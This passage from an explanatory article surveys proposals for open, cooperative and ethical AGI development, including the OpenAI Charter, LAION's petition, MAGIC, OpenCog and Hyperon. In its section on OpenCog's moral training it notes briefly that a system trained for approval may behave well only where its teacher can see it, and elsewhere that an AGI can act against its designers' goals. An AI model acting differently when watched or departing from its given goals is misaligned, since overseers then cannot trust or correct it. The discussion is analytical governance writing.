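# Proposals for collaborative and ethical artificial general intelligence research programmes

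## What proposals for shared AGI research ask for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can. Since the early 2000s, researchers, companies, institutes and campaigners have published plans for building it cooperatively, in the open or under ethical guidance. They disagree about who should build it, how much the builders should publish, who should make the decisions and how fast development should go.

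According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), the physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in an article on automated weapons and the risks of technology, but almost nobody noticed. A group of researchers came up with it again in 2001 and 2002 while looking for a book title. By then people used "artificial intelligence" for chess programs and spam filters, and the group wanted a term for the field's original aim, a machine with the whole range of human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the phrase. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2002) soon used it for machines that equal human intelligence and probably surpass it, but this definition gives little help in testing whether a machine qualifies.

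### What counts as AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do "essentially all economically useful tasks that human beings can do", and do them more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. He adds that others mean much less by the term. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, for example, Ethan Mollick uses it for an AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer. He acknowledges that this definition leaves out the physical world, dealings with other people and most actual jobs.

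A programme aiming for AGI as Mollick defines it would need computing power, data and people to test the results. It could reach its goal without robots and regardless of the cost per task. MacAskill's definition, read literally, also covers the work of electricians and surgeons, so a programme would have to build machines that act in the physical world and run them for less than the wages of the people who do that work now. The two programmes would need different budgets and would probably finish in different decades.

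The definition of AGI also determines when commitments apply. The draft treaty that MacAskill wrote for Forethought makes its founding arrangements temporary. Members must agree on permanent ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner, and if necessary an expert committee rules on whether AGI has arrived. The five-year period might be about to start by Mollick's standard, but it could be a long way off by MacAskill's. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work" and promises to help a rival that gets close to it first, so whoever decides what "most" means has some control over when that promise applies.

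OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* presents the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems, which gives a developer no obvious place to stop. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) aims at frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. This target moves every year, but a member state can check whether the project has reached it. Some critics doubt that AGI is a coherent goal at all.

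Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. MacAskill's project would build AGI first and then superintelligence. But some people use the two terms interchangeably, as Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) point out in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. A legal ban on superintelligence would close down AGI projects too, but only if the terms mean the same thing.

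### Principles, programmes and calls to slow down

The texts fall into three groups, and a reader can usually tell them apart by whether a finance ministry could estimate the cost of what each one asks for.

A statement of principles, which sets out how a developer intends to behave, cannot be priced. OpenAI's Charter is mostly a statement of this kind. In it, the company expects to need "substantial resources" but gives no figure.

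A programme proposal sets out who should do the research, with what resources and under what rules. Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) wrote one for LAION, a German non-profit that does AI research. Their *Petition for keeping up the progress tempo on AI research* calls for a publicly funded computing centre with at least 100,000 specialised AI chips, a request specific enough for an official to estimate its cost.

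Calls to slow down AI development ask developers to stop or hold back, but they need not include a plan for what happens afterwards. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. The MAGIC proposal, which Miotti co-wrote three years earlier, is both a call to stop and a research programme. Under it, a single international body would continue advanced AI development while everyone else halted theirs. The proposal leaves open how governments could be brought to agree to the halt.

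The Charter is also a mixed case. It has no budget, but it names a builder (OpenAI) and contains a rule for dealing with rivals, so it is fair to compare it with the programmes.

### What "cooperative", "open" and "ethical" can mean

Cooperation can mean sharing results, as when two laboratories publish all their papers, though they may still be racing each other. It can also mean pooling resources, and the argument for that is financial. Abecassis and 28 co-authors write for "bridge powers", mid-sized economies outside the United States and China that have researchers, data and computers but could not keep up with the frontier alone. Members would pool their resources to compete with everyone outside the group. They put American computing power for AI in October 2025 at 1,079,000 H100 equivalents (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip) and that of the other G7 countries together at 79,000.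 They project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028.

An agreement not to race is a third kind of cooperation, and it requires neither shared funds nor published papers. In this literature, a race is a contest in which developers cut safety work for fear that a rival will finish first. The Charter's promise to a rival is meant to prevent such a race. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* similarly suggests that the most advanced efforts might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used to create new models.

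The word "open" is ambiguous because people apply it to at least five things: research results, source code, model weights, the purposes a system serves, and the decisions of those who run it. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) mean open code, and their example is OpenCog, the open-source AGI project they were working on. Outsiders can find mistakes in public code, but they can also copy it and build something dangerous, as Goertzel and Pitt admit.

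Schuhmann and colleagues want open models and access to the training data, since researchers who have only the finished model cannot tell what it learned from. Even when a model's weights, the trained numbers that let anyone who has them run it, can be downloaded, they may come with conditions. Abecassis and colleagues point out that Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids most military uses.

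A developer can be open about a system's purposes by publishing what the system should pursue and for whom. MacAskill would have member governments vote on these purposes, which they could hardly do without seeing them, while the weights stay encrypted and split among the founding members. Openness about decisions can also be combined with tight control of the machines. In October 2026, about 400 scientists asked for a registry of serious security incidents at AI developers, to be made public eventually, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They also want developers to keep frontier models cut off from outside networks at first. A laboratory could therefore be open about its purposes and decisions while tightly restricting access to its models, so the term "open AGI" is unclear unless it specifies what is open.

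"Ethical" covers at least four different requests.

- Rules of conduct bind the developer. In its Charter OpenAI accepts a primary duty to humanity and undertakes to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. OpenAI is also the judge of whether it has kept its word.
- Outside oversight gives that judgement to somebody else. Schuhmann and colleagues choose elected institutions. OpenAI, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, favoured independent audits before the release of new systems.
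- Values built into the system are the concern of Goertzel and Pitt. They use Eliezer Yudkowsky's term "Friendly AI" for advanced AI that acts for human benefit, and they don't believe anyone can guarantee it. They hope to improve the odds, for instance by teaching the system ethics in stages and giving it a stable hierarchy of goals. As to whose ethics, they suggest a blend of divergent views in which each party can still find enough of its own.
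- A fair division of benefits concerns who gains once the system works. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis would share the gains among the states that sign. MacAskill reserves 10% of his project's equity for countries in good standing, half of it in equal shares per country and half by population.

Meeting one of these requests does not meet the others. For example, a project could divide its profits fairly and still build a system that nobody can control.

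### Five proposals side by side

| Proposal | Who builds | What is published | Who decides | What happens to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCog, as Goertzel and Pitt describe it (2012) | Anyone who joins the open-source project | Code and designs | No closed elite; values come from a blend of many views | They carry on and may copy the code; bans probably would not work |
| OpenAI Charter (2018) | OpenAI | Most research at first, less as safety and security concerns grow | OpenAI | They compete, but OpenAI promises to stop and help a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first |
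| LAION petition by Schuhmann and colleagues (2023) | A public centre run by machine-learning and supercomputing researchers | Models, training data for researchers, safety results | Elected institutions in the participating countries | They carry on; the authors reject a slowdown |
| MAGIC by Hausenloy and colleagues (2023) | One international body | Little: research needs vetting even before researchers from member states see it | Member states, under a treaty | Training above a set amount of computing power becomes illegal |
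| Bridge-power blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues (2025) | A partnership of mid-sized economies with a few core sites | Findings go to members; the founders choose whether to license or release models | Member states oversee appointed managers | They carry on, and the partnership competes with them |

None of the five combines full publication with a ban on rivals, because published weights would give outsiders what the ban forbids them to make. The column on who decides is the least detailed. "Elected institutions" could mean a parliamentary committee or a council of ministers, which would run a computing centre very differently. MacAskill's later plan is unusual in specifying vote shares, with 52% for the United States.

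### From the 2000s to late 2026

- 2002: Legg and his colleagues settle on the name AGI. Workshops under that name follow from 2006.
- 2008: Goertzel and others start OpenCog.
- 2016–2018: OpenAI's official filings for 2016 and 2017 include a wish to share its work openly, as Fortune (2026) found when it compared them. In the Charter of 2018 the company already expects to publish less.
- March 2023: LAION launches its petition in answer to an open letter that asked for a pause, an approach it considers misguided, as Analytics India Magazine reported. The count on openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) reached 3,627 signatures.
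- October 2023: Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose MAGIC.
- November 2025: Abecassis and colleagues publish the bridge-power blueprint.
- January 2026: MacAskill proposes "Intelsat for AGI", after the international body that set up the first global satellite communications network. In the version that Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) summarises, the United States runs the project from day to day and other countries get a real say over a few large decisions.
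- April 2026: OpenAI issues new principles and leaves out the promise to stop and help a rival, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.
- September 2026: World leaders at the United Nations call for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomes this for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, and asks for practical solutions. The same month the mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos (2026), in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, calls on scientists to organise an institutional response of their own.
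- October 2026: The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft ask for state oversight of automated AI research.
- 30 November 2026: Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each step up, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

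After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that AGI already existed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, where a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests. Mollick judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI but said it still falls well behind people in important areas. Anthropic reported that its systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development under only general direction in August, up from 1% in March, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said AGI was five to ten years away; he now expects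 it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

Those dates are near enough to fall within current governments' plans, and politicians have begun to take sides. In the US Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, thinks the existing AI Act is enough to deal with rogue systems.

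## The case for building AGI as a worldwide open-source project

Bill Hibbard's 2008 paper *Open Source AI* argues that anyone who wants to should be able to study the design of a machine more intelligent than people. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, starts with corruption. Legislators act for voters and company directors act for shareholders, but either may serve themselves instead. The usual safeguard is to let the people they represent see what they are doing. Hibbard thinks the designers of superhuman AI, and the officials and executives who pay for it, also act for all of humanity, whether they like it or not. He wants the law and public opinion to recognise this and require openness from them, including an open design.

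He thinks secrecy is more dangerous with AI than with nuclear weapons. A small group that used nuclear weapons would destroy productive capacity and lose its legitimacy, so it has reasons to hold back. If the same group used AI selfishly, it would become more powerful and could use it to stop anyone else from building their own.

Hibbard's second argument is that publishing the design would help people find mistakes in it. Yudkowsky hoped for a design with a proof that it would stay friendly to humans however far it developed. Legg had argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world, and Yudkowsky replied that he only wanted to prove something about its intentions. Hibbard doesn't accept the distinction, because a machine has to carry out its intentions in the physical world. If there can be no guarantee, he says, the next best thing is for as many intelligent people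 as possible to look for flaws. He would want the design published even if a proof existed, because proofs often contain errors and because outsiders could check that the machine met the proof's conditions.

Hibbard also expects AI to become a political issue, and thinks an open design would reassure people that they and the experts they trust have a part in the decisions. His evidence for open development is Vis5D, a program for displaying data in three dimensions that he made open source in 1989. None of the problems he had feared came up, and the people who joined the project were generous and helpful. He calls this anecdotal, and it is weak evidence for open-source AGI because hardly anyone stands to gain from misusing a visualisation program.

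His plan also relies on a forecast that years or even decades would pass between human-level AI and an explosive increase in its intelligence. That gap would give democratic governments time to put their resources behind an open design and win.

### Against guarantees, bans and elites

When Goertzel and Pitt took up the argument in 2012, they could apply it to OpenCog, a program that combined several methods of learning and reasoning over one shared store of knowledge, the Atomspace. Its developers were using it to control game characters and robots.

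They give three reasons for doubting that anyone can prove an AGI friendly. The proof would probably need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. It would need a formal definition of friendliness, and moral philosophers have long struggled to define human morality formally. If the proof depended on the system's surroundings, it would also need a formal description of the physical world, and physics has no complete and consistent theory to base one on.

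Their case against a ban begins with what they call an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that convinces the public and politicians that human-level AGI is close. Some countries might then ban AGI, they argue, but others would continue because of the benefits. Cheating would be hard to detect, since AGI research has no equivalent of a nuclear test that other countries can pick up from a distance. A failed ban could leave the first AGI to "rogue nations" that care less about ethics.

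A ban before that moment would have to distinguish early AGI from useful narrow AI, which does one kind of task. Goertzel and Pitt don't think anyone can do this reliably. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts tried to design tests but reached no definitive conclusion. Goertzel and Pitt ask how intelligent a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot would have to be before a government banned it.

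This part of the argument applies less well to later proposals such as MAGIC, which limit the computing power used to train a system. Inspectors could measure that without having to decide whether the result is general. But the paper's point about countries that refuse to join still applies.

Goertzel and Pitt also distrust "self-appointed elite groups" that claim to know what is best for everyone, even if the members are saints. Someone could subvert the group's leadership, an outside power could seize the project, or a member could defect for money or power. Despite these arguments, Goertzel and Pitt describe their preference for open code as an intuition.

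### How the nine measures work

Goertzel and Pitt say nobody can estimate how far their nine measures would improve the odds of a friendly AGI. The first measure is to give the system all the faculties that people use in moral judgement. Goertzel and Pitt match six kinds of memory to six kinds of ethical knowledge. For example, memory of past events lets the system compare a new situation with earlier ones. Memory of procedures holds good habits, including some whose reasons the system couldn't explain.

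The second measure is to teach the system ethics in an order it can follow, with basic lessons such as sharing before abstract ideas about justice. The proposed stages draw on two psychologists, Lawrence Kohlberg, who studied reasoning about justice, and Carol Gilligan, who studied empathy. At the first stage, the system shows no consistent concern for others. It then learns the golden rule and the idea of law, but empathises mostly with those who resemble it. A mature system makes its principles coherent and uses reason to extend its empathy to unfamiliar people and situations. At the final stage, it feels compassion for all sentient beings and is willing to revise its deepest beliefs.

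OpenCog's lessons were to take place in a game, with a human player as the teacher. OpenCog controls a character that starts out wanting the teacher's approval. When the character makes a moral choice, the teacher rewards or reproaches it and explains why. OpenCog also watches how the teacher treats other players, so teachers have to follow their own rules. After enough episodes in different game worlds and robot bodies, OpenCog looks for patterns across the episodes and uses them to reason about new situations. One weakness is that a system trained to seek approval may learn to behave well only where the teacher can see it.

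For the third measure, a stable hierarchy of goals, the authors deliberately depart from human psychology. People drop goals, pursue several that conflict and often abuse power when nobody is supervising them. An AGI should work differently:

1. The designers give it one or more top goals.
2. It works out subgoals from these, perhaps with guidance from its teachers.
3. It spends a large part of its activity, though not necessarily all of it, on pursuing them.

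To keep a top goal stable, they suggest defining it through a network of related concepts. If the goal itself were removed, these concepts might still push the system's behaviour in much the same direction. One of the top goals should also be to understand the others better, so that the system can balance conflicting goals instead of swinging from one to another.

OpenCog's actual top goals in 2012 were much simpler. Its game characters tried to keep up their energy, reduce uncertainty about the world and find company. The developers hadn't chosen these goals to make the system friendly, so their experiments could show how goals interact but not whether a friendly goal would last. Goertzel and Pitt also concede that a system can act against the goals its designers gave it.

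The fourth measure is meant to slow early self-improvement. An AGI that understood its own source code could improve it, get better at improving it and perhaps go from human level to far beyond it within days or even minutes. Goertzel and Pitt want the AGI to have a built-in motivation to consult people and other AGIs as it modifies itself, so that it makes as few changes as possible in isolation. This is almost the opposite of "boxing", or confining an AGI to an environment with little outside contact. They accept that consultation would slow the system down. The slowdown is awkward for an open project, since a rival could copy the code and remove the motivation to consult.

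Their fifth measure is to connect the AGI closely to the internet and the people on it, which they call the Global Brain. This would give the AGI many teachers at once and help with the sixth measure, finding out what humanity wants from it.

Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that a program should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. Goertzel and Pitt see no strong reason to expect everyone's extrapolated wishes to converge, and they would rather people worked out what they want themselves. They borrow a method that Adam Kahane and Peter Senge describe in a book on conflicts such as the one over ending apartheid in South Africa. People with opposing views explore several possible futures together in great detail. In the process they come to understand each other, hold their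 abstract positions less firmly as they discuss concrete cases, and find ideas that neither side had before.

The resulting blend, which is different from an average of people's views, can then guide the AGI's top goals. Doing this for all of humanity would require online tools that encourage long conversations between people who normally avoid each other, and these tools would have to exist before the first powerful AGI. One suggestion is that an AGI could moderate the discussions, but that AGI would already need goals of its own, and somebody would have to choose those without the blend.

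The seventh measure is to create a community of AGIs with similar ethics, which could correct a member that went wrong unless it had already become far more powerful than the rest. The eighth is to develop the theory of AGI ethics alongside the software, and the ninth is to start serious AGI work early. Goertzel and Pitt also consider allowing more time for the theory by building an "AGI Nanny", a system with the power to police the world and block more advanced AGI until people understood it better. They ask how it could come to power ethically but don't answer, and its builders would be the kind of elite they distrust.

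### A petition and a roadmap

*Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 petition by Hibbard, Baladis, Goertzel and colleagues, calls for the development and use of advanced AI to be as open as possible. iCog Labs, an Ethiopian company that contributed to OpenCog, put the petition online.

An accompanying article of the same name by Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues calls for openness about how AI works and what its owners use it for. If computer scientists everywhere can see how a system works, they can look for vulnerabilities and propose fixes, as they do with Linux. Openness about uses would help people resist manipulation. Internet companies already used AI to predict what their users would do and to sell them products and political candidates, and the authors thought persuasive messages might one day be hidden in ordinary conversations with machines. If the public knew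 about military uses, it might press for treaties like those on biological and chemical weapons. People in poorer countries could also adapt open-source AI to local needs without waiting for a corporation to find a profitable way to sell it to them.

The petition set companies no deadline and did not list what they should publish, so a company could agree with it and change very little. The article praised Google and Facebook for releasing open-source versions of their AI systems and welcomed OpenAI's early interest in open-source software. It also named other open projects, including the largely Japanese Whole Brain Initiative. But it acknowledged that closed development had far more money, computing power and people. Hibbard's 2008 plan had relied on governments to give an open design the advantage in resources.

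People who join OpenCog contribute to a common program. In November 2016, the AI company GoodAI proposed another way to share the work. In *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, Rosa and Feyereisl (2016) suggested splitting the research problem into parts that separate groups could work on with their own methods.

GoodAI describes intelligence as a tool for finding solutions, and a skill as anything that narrows the search. A newborn has almost no chance of getting to an airport, but a child who has learned to crawl and then to walk has a better one. GoodAI's roadmap therefore lists the skills an AGI needs, roughly in the order it should acquire them. Programmers would build in some of the skills, and the system would learn the rest in a "School for AI", a simulated toy world with simplified physics. When no existing system could solve the tasks for a skill, GoodAI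 could give the research problem to a university, a company or even a hobbyist.

Two other parts of the plan were meant to unify this effort. An independent AI Roadmap Institute would translate different groups' plans into common terms, compare them and point out what nobody was working on. GoodAI also planned a competition, with a multimillion-dollar prize, for a system that learns gradually by building on its earlier skills.

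Rosa and Feyereisl saw that the problems might be hard to separate. Under their rules, a chess program would not count as a solution unless it had learned chess by building on simpler skills, so an outside group might need GoodAI's current system before it could start on the next problem. If the groups represented their solutions differently, the solutions might also be impossible to combine. OpenCog partly avoided this difficulty by having its methods share the Atomspace, but contributors then had to accept its design.

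### From OpenCog to Hyperon

By 2021, part of the OpenCog community was working on a new version called Hyperon while the old one remained in use, according to *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021). According to *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), the developers kept the main ideas about how a mind works but redesigned the software from scratch to run at a larger scale.

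The Atomspace is now a metagraph, a network whose links can connect to other links as well as to items. The main addition is MeTTa, a programming language whose programs are part of the Atomspace and change other parts of it when they run. A program can therefore rewrite programs, including those that determine how the system thinks. In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt treated self-modification as a speculative danger, but it is a basic feature of Hyperon.

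Hyperon can also use large language models. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes a "Neural Space" through which MeTTa programs can query outside neural networks much as they query the Atomspace. Logical reasoning in the Atomspace could guide how a language model is retrained. Using outside models lets an open project benefit from the frontier companies' progress, but outsiders can no longer inspect the whole system if it relies on one of those companies' closed models.

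The project's backers have changed too. The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, helped start OpenCog and sponsored some of Goertzel's early AGI work, as Shapira recalls in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. By 2012 the institute preferred closed development. SingularityNET, which Goertzel founded, now develops Hyperon with Fetch.ai and CUDOS, its partners in the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance.

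The alliance has its own crypto token and is building ASI:Chain, a blockchain, which is a shared record kept by many computers. In the DL News interview *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*, Goertzel said that AI programs would pay one another for computing power and memory over the network, and that contributors could earn money there without depending on the big cloud companies. If enough people used it, the network could give open AGI research its own income. But when the alliance presented it at Web Summit in Lisbon, it was still a test version for developers and moved only test assets.

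At the same event the alliance released Hyperon Alpha 1, an early version for developers and researchers to experiment with. The alliance reported that the Atomspace and MeTTa were now extremely fast, at least on sparse tasks with a lot of pattern matching, but that improvements for denser workloads were still to come. Alpha 1 is therefore weakest at the dense calculations that large neural networks, including frontier models, mostly depend on.

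The announcement includes no score on any test also used for frontier models, so it gives no basis for comparing Hyperon with GPT-6 Astra. Goertzel thinks the companies are taking the wrong approach, and says in AGI Society's *AGI-26 Confirms Keynote Speakers and Expanded Lineup for San Francisco Conference* (2026) that serious AGI researchers understand that scaling up language models won't produce full human-level AGI. Even if he is right, Hyperon may not be the better approach. Until it has results on shared tests, the argument for it rests on its design.

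Goertzel hopes to draw in many more people. The annual AGI conference, which he co-founded in 2008, partnered with the AI Collective for its July 2026 meeting. The AI Collective, a network of AI builders that claims more than 250,000 members, promised them speaking slots, workshops and contact with researchers (The AI Collective, 2026). The partnership may bring Hyperon new contributors, but it doesn't commit anyone to work on the project.

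The movement distrusts elites, yet it depends heavily on Goertzel. According to DL News, he heads SingularityNET, the ASI Alliance, the OpenCog Foundation, the AGI Society and the company TrueAGI. The conference programme also lists him under BGI Labs (BGI stands for "beneficial general intelligence"). Contributors who disagree with him can copy the open code and start their own version, but they would have to find their own funding.

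### A constitution for AGI

Open code lets people read and copy a system, but it doesn't settle who may decide what the system does. In *Participatory Framework for a Global AGI Constitution*, Smitsman, Goertzel and colleagues propose treating AGI as a global commons that belongs to everyone. A Governance Council, formed through a transparent democratic process, would oversee AGI development and could step in if an AGI posed a clear and imminent threat to the public. An Ethics Council would advise it on human rights and risks to people and the planet. Both councils would include indigenous and marginalised communities.

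Wider groups of participants would vote through a blockchain, using tokens. The richest could buy control, so the suggested safeguards are limits on the number of tokens that count, reputation scores and quadratic voting, in which the price of a set of votes is the square of their number. Someone with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes, while 10,000 people with one token each get 10,000 votes in total. A rich holder could get round this by spreading the tokens over 10,000 false accounts, so the system has to check that each account belongs to a different person. The framework proposes identity checks that collect as little personal information as possible, but collecting less information will make false accounts harder to catch.

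The framework would also write some of the rules into blockchain programs, which would monitor compliance and raise an alarm if an AGI broke the agreed safety rules. Goertzel told DL News that developers will be able to verify what MeTTa code does before they run it. They may manage this for a payment contract, but it is much harder for a system that learns and rewrites itself. In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt gave good reasons to doubt that anyone could prove such a system safe.

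Smitsman and colleagues leave many questions open, including how to stop the councils from abusing their power. They also haven't decided whether the constitution needs a vote, formal adoption or just signatures. This matters most for AGI projects outside the scheme, because a company that never signed would have no obligation to obey the Governance Council, and the council might not know what the company was building. To use its emergency powers, the council would need to find a way to monitor AGI development, which Goertzel and Pitt had argued would be next to impossible.

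## The case for companies bound by public promises

When Goertzel, Hibbard and their colleagues praised OpenAI in 2016, it looked like an ally. It was a new non-profit, funded by rich donors, that wanted to publish its work. But OpenAI planned to make AGI go well by being one of the laboratories that build it. In an early statement of its mission, when it employed 60 researchers and engineers, OpenAI argued that working at the forefront would let it influence the conditions under which people create AGI. In its 2018 Charter, it added that policy work and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient.

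If only a few well-funded laboratories can build AGI, everybody else depends on how those laboratories behave. It makes sense to ask the laboratories for public promises early, while AGI is some way off and they give up little by making them. Employees, journalists and perhaps courts can later hold a company to what it said. The obvious weakness is that the company writes the promise, interprets it and can replace it. OpenAI has been making such promises since 2015, so there is a fairly long record to judge the idea by.

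### What OpenAI promised

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it would build value for everyone rather than for shareholders, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code. It would share any patents with the world and collaborate freely with other institutions. The co-chairs, Altman and Elon Musk, and other donors, including Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services, committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

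In its early mission statement, OpenAI went a little further on secrecy and said it would not keep information private "for private benefit", though it expected to need formal processes for secrecy in the long term. This standard is useful because it lets a laboratory withhold information that is dangerous, but not simply because keeping it secret would be profitable.

The Charter's most unusual promise commits OpenAI to stop competing with a rival and assist it, but only if the rival is "value-aligned" and safety-conscious and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does.

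OpenAI suggested that a project might typically count as close to building AGI if it had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but left the specifics to agreements with each project. This test depends on a forecast, and two honest forecasters could easily disagree about whether the chance is above 50%. It is also unclear whether "success" means building AGI at all or building it safely.

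The words "before we do" cause more problems. Suppose OpenAI gives a rival a 60% chance of reaching AGI within two years and gives itself 65%. The rival has passed the suggested test, but OpenAI expects to finish first and can say it has no obligation. If the rival's managers are equally confident in their own chances, both laboratories keep racing, which is what OpenAI wanted to avoid. The promise works best when one laboratory is far ahead and there is less of a race to prevent.

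OpenAI judges all of this itself. Its contract with Microsoft, which gave AGI financial consequences, once provided for an independent panel to declare that AGI had arrived. In April 2026 the two companies dropped the panel, along with any formal duty on OpenAI to announce AGI, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026). The panel had no power over the Charter, but its verdict would have made it harder for OpenAI to use one definition of AGI with its investors and another with its rivals.

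The word "assisting" is also vague. OpenAI could share its safety research and lend some staff to test the other project's models, or it could go much further and hand over its computing power and model weights. "Stop competing" is unclear too. It could mean that OpenAI stops training frontier models but keeps selling ChatGPT, or that it leaves the business. The other project would also have to agree, and it might not want a recent competitor's engineers inside its laboratory.

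### The promise in autumn 2026

According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, Brockman told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 that he personally thought "we're there". If he is right, no rival can reach AGI before OpenAI, and the promise has lapsed without ever applying.

But he also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which is very different from the Charter's definition based on economically valuable work. Tech Trenches points out that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. GDPval is the closest thing OpenAI has to a test of its definition, though a high score wouldn't have proved that the definition was met, because GDPval covers single tasks and not whole jobs that last for months.

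If Astra isn't AGI, the promise still applies, and Anthropic is the obvious candidate for OpenAI's help. Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises one critic's argument that Anthropic's safety culture already qualifies it and that OpenAI should give up the race. Some evidence supports this. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment. Mollick judged an Anthropic model "almost" AGI, and Hassabis's forecast of AGI in 2028 or 2029 is near the edge of the two-year window.

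The critic must also show that Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI, which is much harder. Nor is it obvious that Anthropic is more careful, since OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September for safety and security work. OpenAI can probably deny in good faith that it owes Anthropic anything. The trouble is that it could say the same in almost any situation unless it had clearly lost.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have ever invoked the promise, but it hasn't clearly withdrawn it either. In June 2026 the Charter on its website still had the same wording as a copy archived in November 2022. But in April 2026 Altman had published five new principles for the company: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Because they leave out the promise, Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that OpenAI would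 no longer step aside.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) partly replaces the Charter's promise. Altman expects "periods" in which OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. This is broader than the Charter's promise in one way, since it doesn't depend on a rival being ahead. But Altman doesn't say what would trigger such a period, and he doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing with anyone. He also says the company will be transparent about when, how and why its principles change, but he doesn't mention the missing promise in the post.

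In June, OpenAI (2026) said the five principles guide how it builds AI. If a rival cited the Charter to ask for OpenAI's help, OpenAI could cite the newer document in response.

OpenAI's view of competition seems to have changed. In 2018 it treated competition in the final stage of AGI development as the danger. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman say that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. Both views may be reasonable, but when a careful rival pulls ahead, the first favours helping the rival in order to avoid a race, while the second favours continuing to compete so that power doesn't become concentrated.

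### Less sharing and more investors

OpenAI's founders had doubts about openness from early on. Ilya Sutskever, its first research director, explained his doubts in an internal email that Willison (2024) quotes. He was worried about a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence very quickly. If safe AI is also harder to build than unsafe AI, he reasoned, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build the unsafe kind, so it would make sense to share less as AGI came closer. He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

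The email is evidence against the accusation that OpenAI became concerned about the dangers of openness only when secrecy became profitable. But it also shows that Sutskever thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes", a motive that the founding announcement doesn't mention. Researchers who joined because OpenAI published its work might reasonably have wanted to know how long it planned to keep publishing.

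In 2019 OpenAI hesitated to release the weights of its language model GPT-2 because it didn't know how they would affect society. Altman now calls this "a misplaced worry", but says it led OpenAI to iterative deployment, its strategy of releasing increasingly capable systems so that society has time to adjust to each one. OpenAI releases most of these systems as online services, so users learn what a model does without learning how it works. By March 2023 OpenAI no longer published its work routinely. It left the model's size, training data and training method out of its technical report on GPT-4, and gave both safety and competition as reasons. Safety fits OpenAI's early mission statement, but competition is hard to distinguish from the "private benefit" that OpenAI had ruled out.

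Money drove the change in corporate structure. A scholar of non-profit accountability sets out the stages in Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*:

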